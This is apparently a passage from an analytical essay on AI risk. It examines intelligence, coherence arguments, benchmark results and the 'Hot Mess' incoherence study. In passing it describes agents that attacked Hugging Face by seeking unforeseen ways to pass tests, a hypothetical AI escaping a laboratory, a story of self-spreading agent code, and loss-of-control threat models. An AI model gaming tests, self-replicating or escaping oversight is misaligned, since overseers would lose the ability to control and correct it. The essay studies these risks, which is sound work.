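Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes today's chatbots as savant systems, meaning that they are better than people at one or more things and clearly worse at others. Schneider's "strict AGI" is a machine that nobody could tell from a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. To meet that standard, developers would have to fix all of chatbots' weaknesses and also make them worse at some things. She warns that people who expect a machine that behaves just like us to arrive before superintelligence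 might be caught off guard.

Even if there were a single scale of intelligence, a machine could pass the human level with a very inhuman mix of strengths, just as climbers can take different paths past the three-quarter mark on their way to a summit. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, because they think there is no well-defined summit.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this sort of mind a "strange intelligence", meaning one unlike ours. An octopus is stranger than a dog, and AI is stranger than either. We should therefore expect it to make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, a change to a picture that is too small for a person to see can make an image classifier give it a completely wrong label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. On this view, the mistake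 reveals a blind spot, much as an optical illusion reveals one of ours, and doesn't prove that such programs understand nothing, as critics have claimed. Neither a single absurd error nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether a system has general intelligence.

If AI is strange, that is a problem for one argument against the risk. Müller and Cannon infer from the human case that a mind with broad competence would also be able to question its goals, and perhaps change them. People do have both abilities, but the two may not go together in machines. A system might be brilliant at strategy and poor at judging what is worth wanting, or the reverse.

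The AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes two meanings of intelligence, success at specific tasks and adaptability to new ones. A chess program has great skill but almost no adaptability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to the psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skills) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning), and they see no principled way to weigh one against the other.

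For the risk argument, adaptability probably matters more than the number of skills an AI has, because people who try to stop it will do things it hasn't encountered before. An AI with a thousand rehearsed skills could be very useful and still be unable to prevent people from shutting it down in an unfamiliar way.

### How uneven current systems are

Chollet started the ARC-AGI series of tests to measure adaptability. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, the player faces unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and has to explore, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

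The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's reasoning between requests and compressed long histories so that the model could reuse earlier work. Similarly, a person who played a long game with a notebook but forgot everything else between moves would do worse than usual, and it would be hard to say whether that performance or her usual one showed how good she was.

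More thinking raised Astra's score with the Standard harness from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the other harness, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards. This suggests that memory limited its score with the Standard harness much more than any inability to solve the puzzles did.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, yet it scored poorly on two-dimensional puzzle games. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. After OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and compress its history, it solved all six levels. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the contrast between Sol's results in mathematics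 and on the puzzles is a good example of strange intelligence.

AI's weaknesses can disappear quickly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention manual dexterity as something AI struggles with, but PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. A production line is more predictable than a kitchen, so this result doesn't refute their point, but a list of things AI can't do is a poor basis for long-term safety.

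Astra's near-perfect score is strong evidence against the view that AI has only rehearsed skills. It is weaker evidence about how AI would perform in the wider world, where a problem may have no solution and other people act without waiting for the AI to move.

METR's time horizon measures something closer to ordinary work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. This gives some support to a single scale of ability, at least within software.

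But most employers would not leave a model alone with a task if it succeeds only half the time, so METR also calculates a horizon for 80% success. According to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, METR found that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

If length alone decided success, GPT-5 would have completed every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and the two horizons would have been the same. If instead the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the length doubles, a model with these two horizons would fail a fifth of 25-minute tasks and complete a fifth of the tasks that take people 12 and a half hours. Some of this spread is probably luck, since a model may fail a task once and solve it the next time. The rest arises because some tasks are hard for people and easy for models, or the reverse.

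GPT-5 is now an old model, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations, from November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities continued to improve exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

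That last result is consistent with competence developing faster than the ability to judge goals. It is only weak evidence, because scoring someone else's argument is different from questioning one's own aims, and people who are good at philosophy don't always live well.

Real work may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam says that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

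### Whether an explosion needs a single quantity

Ranking two models is easier than saying how much better one is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to say AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model is a big leap, we need a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. He thinks no existing measure of AI capability meets this standard.

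Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore move from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A chart of time horizons could rise steeply for a while just because models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

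The same problem affects claims that AI progress is speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main figure: since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index measures easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Lewis's objection is a further problem. The newest models score higher than any earlier ones, so comparing their gains with past gains requires assuming that a point near the top of the index is worth as much as a point lower down.

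Still, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on machines being good at designing better machines, not really on a single quantity called intelligence. If AI speeds up AI research, and the results speed it up again, the feedback can be real even though nobody can say how intelligent the systems are. METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

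The critique of the linear model is stronger against the next inference, from rapid progress in AI research to rapid progress in everything else. A system that gets much better at writing and testing code will not automatically get better at politics. It might be able to work on its weaknesses, but it would need some way to tell whether it was succeeding, and METR's results suggest that current models have the most trouble with this.

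One can also reject the sequence of narrow, general and superhuman AI without expecting slower progress. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* argues that language models have been general since developers trained them on broad text and people began to use them interactively, because they can attempt any task that someone can describe. On this view, everything since then has been a change of degree, like the improvement in computers after ENIAC, the early general-purpose machine of 1945. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would agree that there is no threshold to wait for. However, the same chapter describes an "exponential climb", which would require the kind of scale they reject.

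### Optimising without reasoning

Some optimisers have no general intelligence. Natural selection, for example, requires only things that copy themselves and differences between the copies that affect how many further copies each one makes. Suppose an antibiotic kills all but ten of a billion bacteria, and those ten happen to be resistant. If the survivors double every half hour, there will be a billion again in a little over 13 hours, and nearly all of them will be resistant, though none needed to understand the drug.

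Selection produces something like instrumental convergence. Lineages that are bad at surviving or gathering resources disappear, so the ones that remain are good at both, though none of them worked out that survival is useful. But selection has no foresight, so it can't prepare bacteria for a drug that no doctor has used. Doctors can exploit this by giving two drugs at once, so that a bacterium needs resistance to both to survive. A process that doesn't reason can kill huge numbers of people, but it is at a disadvantage against opponents who plan ahead.

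*On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* applies a similar thought to the paperclip story. It considers putting every program that can run on finite hardware into a robot body in a simulation of the Earth, and choosing the program that makes the most paperclips. According to the essay, the winner might be a collection of special-purpose skills, such as copying itself and building factories. It couldn't doubt its goal, because then it might stop making paperclips. The essay argues that it would therefore lack self-reflection, ethical understanding and a coherent view of its place in the world, and so wouldn't be a general intelligence.

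One commenter replied that most people use "AGI" for a system that can solve many kinds of problems in many environments, and that some such systems could be unable to question their final goals. This seems right, and it makes the essay's conclusion mostly about how to define "AGI". The winning program is defined as the one that makes more paperclips on a simulated Earth than any other program could. If that requires outwitting governments, the program can do it whether or not we call it an AGI.

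In the discussion, the author made the more substantial argument that an army of robots with true general intelligence would usually beat an army of specialised ones, because war requires creativity and the ability to connect things that seem unrelated. That may well be true, but if those abilities are such an advantage, the program that wins the paperclip contest would probably have them too, unless they require the ability to reject a goal, which the author mostly asserts without argument. The author also accepted that humans would lose to the specialised army because we think too slowly, so the argument is reassuring only if a friendly general intelligence is around to defend us.

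The systems in a collection of specialists might also develop broader abilities. Antikythera suggests that a powerful enough program, trained only to recognise handwriting in enough handwritten treatises, would become able to hold a philosophical conversation. This is speculation, and AlphaGo gained no comparable ability from Go, but handwritten treatises contain much more information about the world than a Go board does.

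*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model that predicts text and has plenty of knowledge but no goals. It has no memory between runs, and each run gives it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it replies with a few lines of code that prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run those programs.

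In the story, the owner doesn't run the code. If she had, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. But one of the programs might also have detected that the others were badly coordinated and queried the model for a fix. Its successors could then have kept records, improved one another, shut down the less organised branches and spread to other computers. None of this was a goal of the model, which produced code for an agent because that was a good answer to the question.

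This is a story, not an experiment, and its later steps need a lot to go right. It makes a plausible case that a system without goals can be one short step away from a system with them. In practice, developers don't need a model to suggest that step, since they build agents on purpose, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But the story doesn't show that narrow competence is enough. The model can program in any language and knows every widely known fact, so it is already a broad system in the terms used earlier, and the code only has to supply a goal.

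### Serious damage from narrow systems

A person can also supply the goal, in which case the AI may need very little breadth. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wanted to develop a new biological weapon wouldn't need AGI, just a model with powerful biological abilities. The same would be true of large cyberattacks. The article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

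In computer security, there is already good evidence that AI systems have abilities that could be used for harm, though not that these would lead to disaster. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI restricted a model called GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, it had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser. A list of such flaws is as useful to people who want to break into computers as it is to those who repair the browser. It is less clear that GPT-6 Cyber is a narrow system. Its name suggests that it is a version of a general model, and the easiest way to build an excellent specialised system may currently be to start with a general one.

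The evidence on biology is less alarming but also less recent. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 participants that tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They found no significant improvement on their main measure. This counts against the idea that a chatbot can easily turn a beginner into a competent biologist. The trial is better evidence than a model's score on a written exam, because laboratory work also takes practice and steady hands.

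However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and 153 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. It also did not test Transformer's main example, an expert with a specialised tool. An expert already has the practical skills that beginners lack, and might be held up by a design problem that a biological model could solve.

### What losing control would take

An AI system could cause serious damage without people losing control of it. Even after a terrible cyberattack, people could still switch the system off, arrest whoever used it and rebuild. If they lost control of an AI, they could no longer stop or correct it. Transformer accepts that this risk, unlike the others, depends on AGI.

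A human attacker using an AI chooses the target, notices when the plan is failing and finds a way round obstacles, so the AI has to contribute only what the attacker lacks. An AI that people are trying to stop must also do these things itself, or get someone else to do them.

An average of a system's abilities is a poor measure of either danger. The danger of misuse depends roughly on the system's best dangerous ability, so System A in the table, which scores 95 for coding, would be more worrying than System B. The danger of losing control depends roughly on the lowest score among the abilities the AI would need. If it needed all three, System B would be the greater threat, even though it never scores above 70.

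But an AI can often work around a weakness. System A could pay people to tell it what is happening in a room. A weakness also protects us only if we know about it and can exploit it in time, and changing two settings might remove it. Humans can't breathe under water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, but we still control what happens to dolphins. An AI would therefore need considerable breadth, including a lot of adaptability, for us to lose control to it, but it wouldn't need to be AGI in the strict sense.

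The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo have debated a more gradual way humans could lose control. Christiano worries that easily measured goals, such as profit, are easier to pursue, so the firms and machines that pursue them will gain influence over the future at everyone else's expense. Only human reasoning steers the future at present, and he expects automated reasoning to take over more and more of that role. Ngo replied that powerful narrow AI should also make people better at steering the future. He thought AI systems that deliberately suppressed human objections would sound less like narrow tools and more like a misaligned AGI with plans of its own.

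Ngo and Christiano applied the distinction to Facebook's news feed. Ngo thought it pushed society towards political polarisation in a weak sense, without being an agent. Christiano compared it to a toaster, since even a good toaster makes toast without steering the world towards more toast. He was more concerned about something like A/B testing, where a company shows users different versions of a page and keeps whichever scores better. Like natural selection, this requires no understanding, but if a company scaled it up to more users and longer periods, it would steer the future towards whatever the score measured. Christiano agreed, though, that such methods can steer the very long-term future only if the system can generalise beyond what it has tried. So neither thought a narrow system without that ability could take control of the long-term future by itself.

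Nate Soares, who thinks that AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe, has said more bluntly that narrow systems that don't optimise can exist but "won't matter". He gave no argument for this. One possible reason is that building many harmless tools doesn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous agent, which could be much more useful to whoever builds it.

This is plausible as a claim about loss of control, but it is hard to defend as a claim about all serious risks, because a tool that designed an effective pathogen could do great harm. Narrow tools could also affect who ends up in control. Some might help people find and repair security flaws before an AI could exploit them. However, an AI with broad abilities but mediocre skill in biology could use a specialised biological model just as a human attacker would.

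## Whether more capable agents act more as if they had one goal

Coherence is how well an agent's behaviour fits the pursuit of one consistent goal, though researchers have measured several quite different things under that name. The paperclip maximiser is fully coherent, because everything it does serves its only goal. People have broad abilities, but most of us pursue several goals that conflict. An AI could likewise have every ability it needed to escape human control and still turn to a different project each hour. Many people who worry about AI expect real systems to become more coherent as they become more capable, mainly because inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage. Others think that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent.

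### The cost of going in circles

Suppose a stamp collector prefers blue to red, green to blue and red to green, and will always pay $1 to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with a red stamp. A dealer swaps it for a blue one, then a green one, then the original red one, and collects $1 each time. She now has the same stamp and $3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the dealer can repeat the trades and take another $3 each time.

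Her preferences violate transitivity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions for expected utility to represent an agent's preferences. The others are completeness, independence and continuity.

This simple pump works only on a short-sighted collector. If she knows that the dealer will make three offers in a row, she can foresee that taking the green stamp would lead her to buy back the red one. She prefers blue to red, so she stops at blue, having spent $1 on a swap she wanted. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to exploit agents that know every offer in advance, including some for agents that violate the other three conditions.

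People who expect advanced AI to be coherent often argue like this:

1. An agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser will sometimes follow a plan that is worse than another in some way it cares about, and better in none.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI would not do that.
3. Therefore a sufficiently advanced AI will act like an expected-utility maximiser.

They usually add that such an AI would seek resources and resist being switched off. The way developers train AI gives step 2 some support. If they grade a system on its results, going in circles lowers its grade, so training will tend to remove the habit.

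### Being undecided without being indifferent

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes step 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. Other theorems do, but they concern beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that rain and no rain are each 60% likely would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, losing 20 cents whatever the weather. That is a reason to have consistent probabilities, but it doesn't limit what to want. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding inferior plans with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

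The remaining arguments, the money pumps, need their own assumptions. Completeness requires that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Thornley concentrates on this condition because the best money pumps for the other three assume it.

A person can lack a preference between two things in two ways. Someone choosing between two pots that each contain $10 is indifferent, and an extra dollar in either pot would make her prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but an extra dollar with the egg probably wouldn't make her prefer it. Thornley calls this second kind a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

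A dealer might try to exploit this gap in her preferences. He offers her a choice between the egg with a dollar and the album. She has no preference, so she may take the album. He then offers to swap the album for the egg without the dollar, and again she has no preference, so she may accept. She now has the egg alone when she could have had the egg and a dollar.

But she doesn't have to accept both times. She can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She has turned down the egg with the dollar, so she won't take the egg without it, and she keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the rule also never requires it to act against its preferences.

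This objection seems to me to succeed against the argument as a proof, because an agent can avoid sure losses and still have goals that no single utility function captures. But such an agent could still be dangerous. Suppose a machine wants more paperclips and more staples and can't compare the two. It still prefers a world with more of both, so it has a reason to build on any wilderness it doesn't value. Gaps in an agent's preferences make it harder to describe with one number, but most of the danger in the paperclip story comes from what the agent's goals leave out.

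### Almost any behaviour maximises something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has a different objection, which applies even if step 3 is true. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others. For example, the stamp collector who swaps stamps in a circle and pays $3 is a perfect maximiser if her utility function gives a value of 1 to any life in which she does this and 0 to every other life. A rock is also a perfect maximiser if its utility function rewards lying still. Since some behaviour isn't directed at any goal in the ordinary sense, Shah concludes that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

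*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls this technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between the two ideas. One way to connect them is to restrict what the utility function can be about. If the collector cares only about which stamp and how much money she ends up with, her round trip is simply a loss, and no utility function of that kind makes sense of it. The money-pump argument then has some force, but only if the agent cares about results and not about how it gets them.

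There are good reasons to expect some AI systems to act more as if they had one goal as they become more capable. A coding agent is rewarded for passing tests, and a Go program for winning. But these reasons come from how the systems are trained, and a system trained to imitate people or follow a procedure might pursue results much less. So the argument depends on what developers do, as does the argument about which goals an AI is likely to have.

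Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a more modest conclusion against Shah. She argues that coherence arguments point to a force towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This force can be weak or strong, and other factors can oppose it. Her claim is more useful than a proof would have been, because one can ask how strong the force is.

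### Between a thermostat and a maximiser

Grace took up the question of strength a year later in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of weak points in the case for AI risk. She pointed out that people use "goal-directed" to mean several things, and that the kind useful to employers may not be the kind that leads to a drive to control the universe.

Grace describes a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The range starts with an ordinary thermostat, followed by a better one that also opens and shuts the windows. A system much further along renovates the house, pays for research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire, all for the same purpose. No physical system reaches the far end, perfect maximisation, because that would take too much computation. Grace calls everything short of it a pseudo-agent, including people.

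A weak pseudo-agent can still be very useful. Grace imagines a household robot made of an enormous number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It tidies the house reliably, but it doesn't look for new ways to have a tidy house, and none of its rules would lead it to improve itself. In a situation its rules didn't cover, it would probably do something pointless.

Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. Grace argues that if strong maximisers tend to cause unwelcome surprises, customers will pay for a level of goal-directedness somewhat below the maximum. She adds that this level may still be too high for everyone else, because the customer doesn't suffer all the harm.

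An inconsistent system that tries to correct itself might also fail to become consistent. In Grace's example, a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Bananas, oranges and pears are now equal, which makes them all worse than apples, but the system still prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are still inconsistent. Grace thinks most repairs would probably do better than this, but nobody has shown that a series of them would lead to one sensible goal.

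Her account of what goal-directedness requires holds up better than her guess about what training produces. In 2022 she thought the AI of the time was closer to the household robot with the rules. Four years later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for new ways to pass, in places nobody had prepared them for. They were well beyond that robot, at least within a single exercise.

Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, offer an explanation for this kind of change based on how models are trained. Early language models learned by imitating human text, and they became much better at reasoning without seeming to maximise anything. Developers then added a stage that rewards long chains of reasoning for reaching a correct answer in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. This is closer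 to how AlphaZero learned, and Salib and Goldstein think it might push models back towards the strange single-mindedness of the older stories. If they are right, coherence depends more on how a system is trained than on how intelligent it is.

### Asking people to rank sixty minds

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be, which is the opposite of what the money-pump argument implies. He pointed out that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly sabotage their own plans.

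He tested the idea with the help of 14 acquaintances, who all had or were studying for a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, he shuffled the lists, and nobody ranked both qualities.

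The more intelligent one group ranked a living creature, organisation or AI model, the less coherent the other group ranked it. This pattern was clearer within each category than across all three. The judges considered AI models far less coherent than animals at the same level of intelligence.

The survey is ingenious, but it is weak evidence about AI. Eleven people with similar backgrounds ranked the entries based on opinion, not observation. They mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests that they weren't all judging the same thing. The coherence question combined three questions: whether one could explain the entity's behaviour as optimising a single utility function, whether the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and whether the entity was a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

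Having complicated goals is different from undermining oneself, though a judge could call either incoherent. Someone who raises a family, runs a business and plays the cello is hard to describe with a simple utility function, but their goals may not interfere with one another much. Someone else may have a single goal, to give up smoking, and undermine it by repeatedly going back to cigarettes.

Sohl-Dickstein raises a similar problem himself. Crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but a crow does more things that we don't understand, so it looks less coherent to us. A superintelligence with an elaborate plan might look incoherent for the same reason.

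The choice of entries could also have affected the result. If organisations become well known mainly by being clever or by being well coordinated, the well-known ones that lack one quality will tend to have the other. The two qualities will then look opposed even if they are unrelated among organisations in general.

Even if intelligence reduces coherence, a more intelligent system might still be better at achieving its goals. Humans, for example, have wiped out many species that were probably more single-minded than we are. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently would then have an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently would have an effectiveness of 30.

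### Asking a model the same question thirty times

Sohl-Dickstein later co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which used measurements rather than opinions to study whether AI models make the same mistake each time or a different one. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 12 four times in a row. Another answers 8, 12, 8 and 12. Every answer is off by 2, so both models have an average squared error of 4. But the first model's average answer is 12, so its error comes entirely from a consistent mistake, while the second model's average is exactly right and its error comes entirely from inconsistency. In general,

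error = bias² + variance

where bias is the distance from the average answer to the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from their own average. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. To score a whole test, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over the questions and divide by the total error. For multiple-choice tests, they mainly use a version of the same split that compares sets of probabilities.

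They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. On one question about disconnection, which they chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time.

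On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This could be because models think for longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the *same* question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer answers were about as accurate but much less consistent with one another. This is the best result in the paper, because the difficulty of the question can't explain it.

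Models became more accurate when their settings gave them a larger reasoning budget, and error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Thinking longer therefore doesn't necessarily make a model erratic. When an attempt runs long under the same settings, the length may be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters) spent on them. Larger models made fewer errors on every group. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on the easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest ones was noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models mostly showed a similar pattern, except for Llama 3 on the hardest MMLU questions.

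An artificial task gave a clearer result. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function, then let the models take 2,048 steps by themselves. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective faster than learning to pursue it reliably. However, a model in this test always takes the same step from the same position, so the variance must come from the different starting points rather than from differences between repeated attempts at the same task.

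Hägele and colleagues summarise their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The models were among the best available in the summer of 2025, and developers have since built models that complete much longer tasks. The figures are therefore out of date, but this progress doesn't show whether the ratio has risen or fallen. A model could now work for a whole day without losing track of its task and still fail in a different way each time it fails.

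### A better model with a worse score

The main objection is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while everything it measures improves.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| **Model B** | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.8 |

Model B has less bias and variance than Model A and a tenth of the total error, but its error-incoherence score is eight times as high. B would be better at carrying out a plan, though anyone who heard only that it was "more incoherent" would probably expect it to be worse.

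*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection with a similar example, and adds that a rock is perfectly coherent by this measure. The critique also says that the results for model size tend to count against the "Hot Mess" paper's emphasis, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For example, larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on four of the five groups of MMLU questions.

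Hägele and colleagues want to know what errors look like, however many there are, and a ratio is a sensible way to measure that. It indicates whether a model that fails will fail the same way again, but not how often it will fail or how much harm it could do.

In the discussion of the critique, a reply from the paper's side accepted that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. It also listed kinds of coherence the study hadn't measured, such as whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another.

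That kind matters more for the risk argument. Suppose an AI behaves well in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it tries to copy itself out of the laboratory and pursues this skilfully to the end. If a good run scores 0 and an escape attempt scores 1, the average is 0.1, so bias² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. The error-incoherence is therefore 0.9, even though the AI acts quite coherently throughout the escape attempt.

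Two other objections are weaker. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to be unpredictable, so a perfect player would count as highly incoherent. This is true of rock-paper-scissors, but most of the paper's tests have a right answer, so there is nothing to gain by varying it. Another commenter thought variance would obviously make up a larger share of the error on harder tasks, since models make more mistakes on them and there is no reason to expect consistent misalignment to increase as well. That may explain why the share differs between easy and hard questions, but not why it differs between short and long attempts at the same question.

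Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule, and almost no such systems optimise a fixed objective. The critique's answer, which it credits to Claude Opus 4.5, is that almost no such systems write grammatical English either. Developers don't choose systems at random, and they are working hard to build ones that can pursue difficult projects for a long time.

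David Johnston defended the measure in the same discussion. A common fear is that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. Such an AI would be good at getting what it wanted, so it should usually fail in the same direction. It could pick a new goal at random each time, but it would then have to remember its choice from one day to the next to get anything done. So if very capable models failed in many different directions, that would count somewhat against the fear. Johnston concluded that the paper provides "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. That seems about right, especially since an AI that was hiding its aims would try to give the expected answers in a test.

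### Consistency in what models say they prefer

One can also test directly for circular preferences. If a model chooses between blue and red, green and blue, and red and green, there are eight possible sets of answers, two of which are circular. A model that answered at random would therefore give circular answers a quarter of the time, so a lower rate is a sign of consistent preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied preferences in this way in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and tested how well a single utility function explained the choices. They reported that the preferences were quite consistent, and more so in larger models. Sohl-Dickstein had written that people should take it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, as they do on this measure.

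This is compatible with the findings about errors. A model can rank outcomes consistently and still make unpredictable mistakes when it repairs software, just as a person can have settled political opinions and often lose her keys.

Choosing between descriptions is also very different from acting. A model that has read millions of human opinions could reproduce a consistent set of them without being disposed to bring anything about. The wording may matter too, since a model might give one consistent ranking when asked politely and another when asked bluntly. A test that requires a choice every time also can't easily detect a preferential gap. Someone who has to pick between the egg and the album will pick one, and the results will record a preference or a tie.

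Each measure can give a misleading answer about danger in both directions:

| Measure | Harmless, but scores as coherent | Dangerous, but scores as incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' rankings (Sohl-Dickstein) | A sea anemone | A powerful government with feuding ministries |
| Consistency of errors (Hägele and colleagues) | A program that always gives the same wrong answer | An AI that tries to escape in one run out of ten |
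| Consistency of stated preferences (Mazeika and colleagues) | A chatbot with fixed opinions that it never acts on | An AI that contradicts itself about trifles but always wants more power |

### Removing the inconsistency

If today's AI systems are incoherent, developers have a strong commercial reason to change that, because customers dislike unreliable products. The methods developers use may reduce variance without reducing bias.

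Hägele and colleagues tested one such method, averaging several answers to the same question. As theory predicts, averaging o4-mini's answers divided the variance by the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging 16 answers reduces the variance to 0.01. The total error falls from 0.20 to 0.05, and error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so most of the remaining error is consistent.

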